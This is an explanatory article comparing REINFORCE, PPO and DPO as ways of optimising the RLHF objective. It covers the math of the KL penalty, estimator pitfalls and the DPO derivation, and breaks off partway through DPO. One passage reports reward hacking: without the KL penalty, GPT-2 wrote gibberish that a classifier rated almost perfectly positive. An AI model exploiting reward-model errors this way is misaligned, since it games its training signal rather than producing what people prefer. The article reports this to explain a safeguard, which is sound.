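# Can simple gradient methods solve RLHF directly? DPO, PPO and REINFORCE compared

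## What RLHF maximises and what "just use gradient ascent" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, while keeping it close to the model it started from. It comes late in training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and, usually, from example responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People compare some of the model's responses, and RLHF makes responses like the ones they chose more likely.

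For several years the usual tool for that adjustment was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm with many components. Two simpler methods compete with it. REINFORCE (1992) samples responses from the model and raises the probability of those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) trains the model directly on the human comparisons, without sampling, using a loss like those of ordinary classifiers. Teachers have introduced each of these two methods as simply applying gradient ascent to the RLHF objective. The methods look nothing alike, so to see how both descriptions can be true, we need to start with the objective.

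### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so in practice we add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

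The model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so it is a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy being trained, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.

The distribution covers an enormous number of responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write 24-token continuations. Each prompt therefore has more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations.

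### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled as preferred ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other as rejected ($y_l$, for "loser"). In *The Post-Training Frontier*, 2026 slides for the Stanford course CS224R, Archit Sharma gives the example of two summaries of a news report about an earthquake in San Francisco. One mentions the quake, the minor damage and the absence of injuries. The other describes the Bay Area as having good weather but being prone to earthquakes and wildfires. Most people would prefer the first summary because it covers the news.

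In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to score texts out of ten. Good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed. Comparisons avoid the problem of scale, but labellers still disagree. When two of the project's hired labellers each chose the best of four texts, they made the same choice 38% of the time for positive sentiment and 46% for summaries, compared with 25% by chance.

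To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the two rewards as follows:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

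The assumption is strong because it reduces everything people care about in a response to one number. *Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's 2026 course on RLHF lists ways real preferences violate it: they drift during labelling, they depend on framing, and in complex cases they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The standard forms of PPO, REINFORCE and DPO all share this weakness, so it does not favour any of them.

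The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The paper that introduced DPO, by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Direct Preference Optimization*, describes the usual recipe. One takes a copy of the SFT model, adds a final layer that produces the number, and adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

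where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. If the network scores the preferred response 1 higher than the rejected one, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the pair adds 1.31. Training pushes the scores apart in the direction of the labels.

Reward models often agree with the preference labels on only 65 to 75% of test comparisons, according to *Life after DPO*, a guest lecture at Stanford (Lambert, 2024).

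### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner average is the expected reward of the policy's own responses: for each prompt $x$, draw $y$ from $\pi_\theta$ and score it with $r_\phi$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, normally the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the number $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. Written out for a single prompt, the divergence is

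$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a divergence of 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.04 and the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.86. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 0.74 and the objective falls to 0.16, which is worse than keeping the reference probabilities.

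Because the divergence is an average over the policy's responses, one can fold it into the reward. The reward for each response is then $r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the objective is the average of that quantity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in code the penalty is often applied at each token, while the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the response.

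The KL penalty is there because the reward model is wrong in places, and an optimiser will find those places. Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without it, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as a stand-in for human judgement. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing passages of fiction in a way that the classifier rated positive. Without the KL penalty, the model continued three unrelated passages with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive on average. The text remained gibberish even with an explicit bonus for variety.

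Staying near the reference model keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Rafailov and colleagues add that the KL penalty preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could settle on one high-scoring answer. In Ziegler's sentiment task, the labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so only the KL term kept the text in coherent English and on the subject of the passage.

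The choice of $\beta$ trades higher reward against staying close to the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model could produce at all (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A large $\beta$ leaves the policy almost unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, by at most 2% per update, to steer the divergence towards a target.

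*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few responses have enormously inflated scores. A policy can then gain a lot of false reward by shifting a tiny amount of probability to those responses, which barely increases the KL divergence.

### Why the objective resists ordinary training

Neural networks learn by gradient steps. Each step computes how a loss changes with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. (Ascending an objective is the same as descending its negative.) This is routine for the reward model because its preference pairs are fixed and don't depend on $\phi$. The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the gradients on individual pairs, and a small batch of pairs gives a good estimate of it.

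In the RLHF objective, the parameters instead determine *which responses the average runs over*. In the two-response example without the penalty, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ of the response with reward 1. The expected reward is then $p$. At $\theta = 0$, where $p = 0.5$, its slope is $p(1-p) = 0.25$, so increasing $\theta$ raises the expected reward. The routine method samples a response, looks up its reward and differentiates that reward. But the reward is a fixed 1 or 0 that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the derivative is zero for both responses. Averaging over any number of samples still gives zero, so the model never learns.

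The expected reward of a language model varies smoothly with its parameters, so it has a gradient, just as the example has a slope of 0.25. Rafailov and colleagues write that the objective "is not differentiable" because language generation is discrete, which is too strong if taken literally. The difficulty is in differentiating through the samples. Each sampled token is a discrete choice, and no gradient passes back through it from the reward of the finished text. Summing over every possible response would avoid sampling, as the example does with two responses, but $10^{112}$ are too many to sum. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (winter 2026) describe the difficulty more exactly. They propose gradient ascent on the expected reward and say that "the problem lies in the estimation" of the gradient.

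### Two answers to one question

There are two ways round the obstacle, and both have gone by the name of gradient ascent.

Sharma's slides take the direct way. They write down the expected reward, propose "Let's try doing gradient ascent!", and set out the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size and $R$ as the reward. (The KL penalty joins the reward some slides later.) Two objections follow at once: the reward may not be differentiable, and somebody has to estimate the average. Sharma's answer to both is the policy-gradient family, with REINFORCE as its simplest member, which uses an algebraic identity to recover the true gradient from sampled responses and their rewards. On this reading gradient ascent means climbing the objective itself, with fresh text from the current model at every step.

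In his lecture of 21 May 2024, Lambert reviewed the RLHF objective and the Bradley–Terry model, then asked on a slide, "What if we just use gradient ascent on this equation?" On the next slide he answered that, "with some math", the result is DPO. In an earlier Stanford talk, *Aligning Open Language Models*, he had explained the idea as taking gradient steps directly instead of first learning a reward model. These steps use stored preference pairs. DPO's loss, like the reward model's, is an average over a fixed dataset, so standard gradient methods can minimise it without sampling new responses.

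DPO performs gradient descent on a loss rather than gradient ascent on $J(\theta)$. The loss is constructed so that, under certain assumptions, the policy that minimises it also maximises $J(\theta)$. Lambert's wording has moved towards this description. His textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describes DPO as gradient ascent that solves the RLHF objective, but the slides for his 2026 course, *Lecture 6*, describe finding the best policy "without RL", using a loss that one can differentiate directly.

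The two camps overlap. Sharma is a lead author on the DPO paper, and his slides present DPO as a simplification of RLHF. Diyi Yang (2026), in *Lecture 7* of Stanford's CS224N, the course that had hosted Lambert, covers gradient ascent by REINFORCE and PPO and then, in the same session, DPO under the heading "Removing the 'RL' from RLHF". The word "just" doesn't distinguish the methods either, since PPO also works by gradient steps. The methods differ in the function whose gradient they follow and the text on which they compute it.

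### Three separate questions

The question of whether simple gradient methods can solve RLHF directly is therefore three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

There is a good case that the methods share an objective, at least on paper. *From Approximation to Emergence* traces PPO and DPO to the same mathematical identity, despite their different implementations. The strength of that case depends on the assumptions behind the identity, including the Bradley–Terry model.

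DPO and REINFORCE can have the same optimum but make different updates. If a response appears in none of the stored preference pairs, REINFORCE may still sample it, score it and change its probability accordingly. DPO's loss has no term for that response, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates for other responses.

Only experiments can show whether the methods produce equally good models. The methods share an optimum, but real training runs don't always reach it because they have limited data and stop early. Their reward models also disagree with a quarter or more of the human labels. The experiments need a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, because the policy that wrote "These These These" had a score close to perfect.

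## From REINFORCE to PPO, 1992 to 2022

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses one line of algebra to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from sampled responses. Differentiating the rewards of those responses would not give this gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) kept the same basic estimate and added parts that make it less noisy or allow several updates from each batch of samples.

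### The REINFORCE gradient

Take a single prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and let $R(y)$ be the reward of response $y$. For the moment, $R$ does not depend on the policy's parameters. The expected reward is a sum over responses, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$$

This is exact but unusable, because the sum runs over every possible response. Sampling can estimate a sum only if it is an average, with each term weighted by its probability, and these terms have no such weights. The log-derivative identity supplies them. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this into the sum gives

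$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses. To estimate it, one samples responses, multiplies the gradient of each response's log probability by its reward, and averages the results. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from any source that returns a number.

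In the earlier example, one response has reward 1 and probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and the other has reward 0. At $\theta = 0$, their log probabilities have slopes of $1-p = 0.5$ and $-p = -0.5$. Sampling the rewarded response gives an estimate of $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and sampling the other gives 0. Each comes up half the time, so the average estimate is 0.25, the true slope of the expected reward.

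A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so REINFORCE weights every token in the response by the same reward.

### Baselines and noise

Adding 10 to both rewards does not change preference comparisons, but the two possible estimates become $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ and $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$. They still average 0.25, though each sample is off by more than 5 and half of the samples have the wrong sign.

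The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average unchanged because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. The proof requires $b$ to be the same for every response the policy might have sampled for a given prompt, but $b$ can differ between prompts. With $b = 10.5$ in the example, both samples give 0.25 and the noise disappears. In larger problems, a baseline near the expected reward usually removes much of the noise, but not all of it.

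Williams suggested using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline, according to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024). A moving average ignores differences between prompts, though a score of 2 might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples several responses to each prompt and sets each response's baseline to the mean reward of the others. For its baseline, PPO trains a network to predict the reward. In each case, the reward minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better a response did than expected.

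Two sources of noise remain. First, a batch contains only a few of the responses the policy could have given to each prompt. Second, each response gets a single score, so if a 200-token answer scores well, REINFORCE raises the probability of all 200 tokens, including those in any clumsy phrase. The errors average out over many samples, but halving the noise takes four times as many samples.

The gradient can also be too small to teach the policy much, which happens when all its responses to a prompt score about the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the RLHF objective vanishes as the variance of the reward under the policy goes to zero. In the two-response example, the slope $p(1-p)$ equals that variance, and at $p = 0.01$ it is only 0.0099. So a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly if its scores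 barely differ.

### The KL penalty as part of the reward

With the KL penalty folded in, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This reward depends on $\theta$, which the derivation of REINFORCE did not allow for. The product rule now gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta + \sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta R$$

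In the second term, $\nabla_\theta R = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, because neither $r_\phi$ nor $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ depends on $\theta$. This term averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the gradient. That leaves $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, the REINFORCE gradient, with no gradient taken through $R$. The RLHF objective therefore needs no new algorithm. One computes the log-ratio for each sampled response, subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the response's score, and runs REINFORCE on the result.

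Suppose the policy in the example has reached $p = 0.9$, while the reference probability is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reshaped rewards are 0.94 for the better response and 0.16 for the worse one, so $p$ keeps rising. With $\beta = 2$, they are −0.18 and 3.22, so $p$ falls until it reaches 0.62, where both responses have a reshaped reward of 0.56.

Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty of this general form in 2026, according to Lambert.

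### Common mistakes in differentiating the penalty

Many programs put the KL penalty into the loss instead of the reward. They estimate the KL divergence from samples and automatically differentiate the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this usually gives the wrong gradient, and found the error in open-source RLHF projects and published pseudocode.

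Practitioners choose between three estimators, which they know as k1, k2 and k3 from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO. The plain log-ratio, k1, is correct on average. But it is noisy and can come out negative, although the divergence itself never can, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out. The alternatives k2 and k3 are never negative. With $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the formulas are

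$$k_1 = -\log u \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2 \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

An estimator can have the right average and the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways: through the number inside the average, and through the probabilities of the responses that the average covers. Its gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

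A program that puts $k$ in the loss computes only the first term, while one that puts it in the reward computes only the second. The table gives the results for the example at $p = 0.9$, where the true divergence is 0.37 and its true gradient is 0.20. A positive gradient means reducing the penalty moves $p$ back towards the reference value of 0.5.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
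|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| k2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| k3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

In the loss, the k1 estimator of the KL divergence has no effect on average and only adds noise. The k2 estimator gives a biased estimate of the divergence but the right gradient. Using k3 pulls the policy towards the reference, but its gradient is that of the divergence with the two distributions swapped, so training converges to a different policy when the objective also includes a reward.

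Putting k3 in the reward is worse. In the example, it pushes the policy *away* from the reference. The policy gives the rarer response much less probability than the reference does, so that response has a large k3 of 2.39, and penalising it lowers its probability further.

Experiments with real models support much of this. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. Runs with k3 in the reward collapsed, partly or completely, at every $\beta$ they tried, and runs with k1 in the loss were often unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Of these two, k1 in the reward, the only one of the four arrangements with an unbiased gradient, produced better models. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, its average advantage was 6% on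 mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training subject. For Llama, the advantage was 16% in mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

Those gains might overstate the benefit of a correct gradient, because the strength of the penalty can differ at the same $\beta$. In the table, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as $\beta$ fell, so some of the gap could come from k1's weaker pull. Tang and Munos instead compared runs at equal divergence from the reference. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, also trained on mathematics, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards. That run stayed close to the reference, where swapping the two distributions hardly changes the divergence. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter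 one, starting far from its target. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

Both teams rewarded correct answers rather than high scores from a model of human preferences, so the size of the effect in RLHF itself is less certain. The problem is easy to fix in any case, either by leaving k1 in the reward or by following *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which reports the value of k3 but backpropagates the gradient of k2.

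### From whole responses to tokens

REINFORCE as derived above treats a whole response as one action, whereas PPO treats each token as an action. The policy chooses each token in a *state* $s_t$, which consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token's reward $R_t$ is its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

The purpose is to give each token credit only for what it could have influenced. A token cannot change penalties that earlier tokens have already incurred, so those terms average to zero and one can drop them:

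$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\sum_{u=t}^{T}R_u\Big]$$

This alone helps only a little. The reward model scores the finished response, so every token still gets the same credit, including those in the clumsy phrase. To separate good tokens from bad ones, the algorithm needs an estimate of how well the response is going partway through.

### The value model and generalized advantage estimation

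PPO uses a *value model*, a network that takes the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the total reward still to come. Training minimises the squared error between its predictions and estimates of the actual totals. The prediction $V(s_t)$ can act as a baseline for each position, which reduces noise in the gradient estimate without introducing bias.

It can also do more. If the predicted reward jumps from 0.5 to 0.7 after a token, that token was probably a good choice, whatever happens later. The change in prediction, plus any reward received on the way, is

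$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ would make later rewards count for less, but the main RLHF papers set it to 1. Generalized advantage estimation combines these changes into an advantage for each token:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. Suppose a three-token response ends with a reward of 1, with no KL penalty. The value model predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second. The changes are then 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, and the advantages are as follows.

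| $\lambda$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that position. This is REINFORCE with a learned baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ each token's advantage depends only on the change in prediction that follows it. The second token's probability therefore rises at $\lambda = 1$, because the final reward was higher than the prediction at that position, but falls at $\lambda = 0$, because the prediction dropped after that token.

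The right choice of $\lambda$ depends on how accurate the value model is. A wrong prediction does little harm as a baseline, because subtracting it doesn't bias the gradient. When $\lambda$ is below 1, however, predictions partly replace the actual outcome, so their errors do bias the gradient. The estimate is also less noisy, because it depends less on what follows the token.

In long responses, the advantage estimate relies heavily on the value model even when $\lambda$ is close to 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the temporal-difference error at the last token of a 48-token summary is scaled down to 9% of its size in the first token's advantage estimate. In a 200-token response, it is scaled down to less than 0.01%.

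### Reusing samples: the ratio and the clip

Generating responses is slow because a model must produce them one token at a time. REINFORCE uses each batch of responses for a single gradient step and then discards it. Taking several steps per batch would require less generation, but after the first step the policy has changed, and the batch is no longer a sample from it. Schulman and colleagues reported that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often change the policy enough to ruin it.

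PPO corrects for the mismatch with a probability ratio. If $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, the ratio for a token is

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the objective becomes the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ over the batch. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose a token as the old one, the token counts double, which makes up for how rarely the old policy sampled it. Before the first step, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as that of the policy-gradient methods above. The correction is only approximate, because it adjusts for the change in each token's probability but not for the changed chance of reaching that point in the text.

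The ratio creates a problem of its own. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 in the old policy and a positive advantage. The objective keeps growing as the probability rises towards 1, where the ratio is 10, all on the evidence of one sampled response. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization, prevented this with a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, but it was complicated to implement. PPO clips the ratio instead:

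$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With the usual $\epsilon = 0.2$, when the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the token's probability passes 0.12. When the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.08. These boundaries are not hard limits, because updates for other tokens can still push the probability past them. If such updates raise a token with a negative advantage to 0.15, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so taking the minimum keeps the gradient that pulls the probability back down.

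Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The ratio objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. With clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average was 0.82. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on the penalty's settings. That penalty measures distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which changes with every batch, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures distance from the fixed reference model. A PPO run in RLHF therefore uses the clip to limit each round of updates and the KL penalty to limit the total change.

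The evidence for clipping came from networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained from scratch to control simulated bodies. Fine-tuning a language model that already writes well is a very different problem, and researchers only later tested whether it also needs clipping.

The full PPO objective adds two terms to the clipped objective. The first is the value model's squared error, which matters when the policy and the value model share parameters. The second is an optional bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

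### Four models in memory

For RLHF, PPO typically keeps four models in memory:

- the policy, which generates responses and learns from them;
- the value model, which learns alongside the policy;
- the reward model, which is frozen and scores finished responses;
- the reference model, which is frozen and supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.

PPO trains a value model alongside the policy, and each can have billions of parameters. REINFORCE with a simple baseline doesn't use a value model, and neither do RLOO and GRPO (a later variant of PPO).

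In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the policy, reward model and value model the same size. They started the value model from a copy of the reward model. They kept its parameters separate from the policy's because early updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters but used 6-billion-parameter reward and value models for all of them. Their 175-billion-parameter reward models had been less stable to train and would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

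### How PPO became the default

Reinforcement learning for text is older than RLHF. In the 2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on automatic scores that measure overlap with human-written text. REINFORCE had a poor reputation for this work. Ahmadian and colleagues list seven papers from 2016 to 2022 as evidence that its gradient estimates were too noisy and that it failed when there were many possible actions. The worry was reasonable, because a model that has not yet learned to write and must choose from tens of thousands of tokens at every step will almost never produce a good sentence to reinforce.

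Ahmadian and colleagues argue that these failures came from random or weak starting points. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so most of the vocabulary hardly matters. But when OpenAI began to apply RLHF to language models, it had recently developed PPO to cope with noise and instability.

RLHF began outside language, in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, using PPO with four passes over each batch of responses. They used only 5,000 human comparisons to train the model to write vivid physical descriptions, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences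 from the source.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation the next year with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. They trained on Reddit posts that came with short summaries written by the posters. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Some of the improvement came from the PPO models writing longer summaries. After adjustment for length, the preference rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model over the human summaries was still about 65%.

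Ouyang and colleagues then used the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its outputs 85% of the time. PPO also made the models worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Mixing in gradients from pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance.

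These results were strong evidence for RLHF but much weaker evidence for PPO, because the headline comparisons were with models trained without reinforcement learning. They did not test whether a simpler policy-gradient method would have done as well. InstructGPT's settings also greatly reduced the need for PPO's ratio and clip. Each batch of 512 responses was split into eight minibatches of 64 and used for a single pass, so each response contributed to only one update, and the policy was at most seven updates away from the one that had generated it.

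## DPO replaces the reinforcement learning step, 2023

Few groups outside the large companies could reproduce InstructGPT's training. Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many were still struggling to build open-source RLHF pipelines, and most open models described as aligned had only been through SFT. On 29 May, Rafailov and colleagues released DPO, which replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop with a single loss on preference pairs. Its derivation has four steps: find the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, write the reward in terms of that policy, substitute that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, and derive a loss from the resulting model.

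### The best policy has a formula

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation again. With the KL penalty folded into the reward, the objective is the average of $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ over the policy's responses. Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

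The denominator is each response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't sum to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

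$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends on the reward and the reference model but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term, the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work on this formula going back to 2007.

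In the two-response example, $\beta = 2$ gives the better response a probability of 0.62, the same value REINFORCE converged to. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.99995.

Knowing the formula does not produce a usable model, because calculating $Z$ means summing over every possible response.

### The reward in terms of the policy

The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

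$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

In the example with $\beta = 2$, the first term is 0.44 for the better response and −0.56 for the worse one. Adding $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.56, recovers the rewards of 1 and 0.

The same relation holds for any policy, including one that is only partly trained. Define the *implicit reward* of a policy as

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

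If this were the true reward, $Z$ would equal 1 and $\pi_\theta$ would be the optimal policy. So every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, which explains the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

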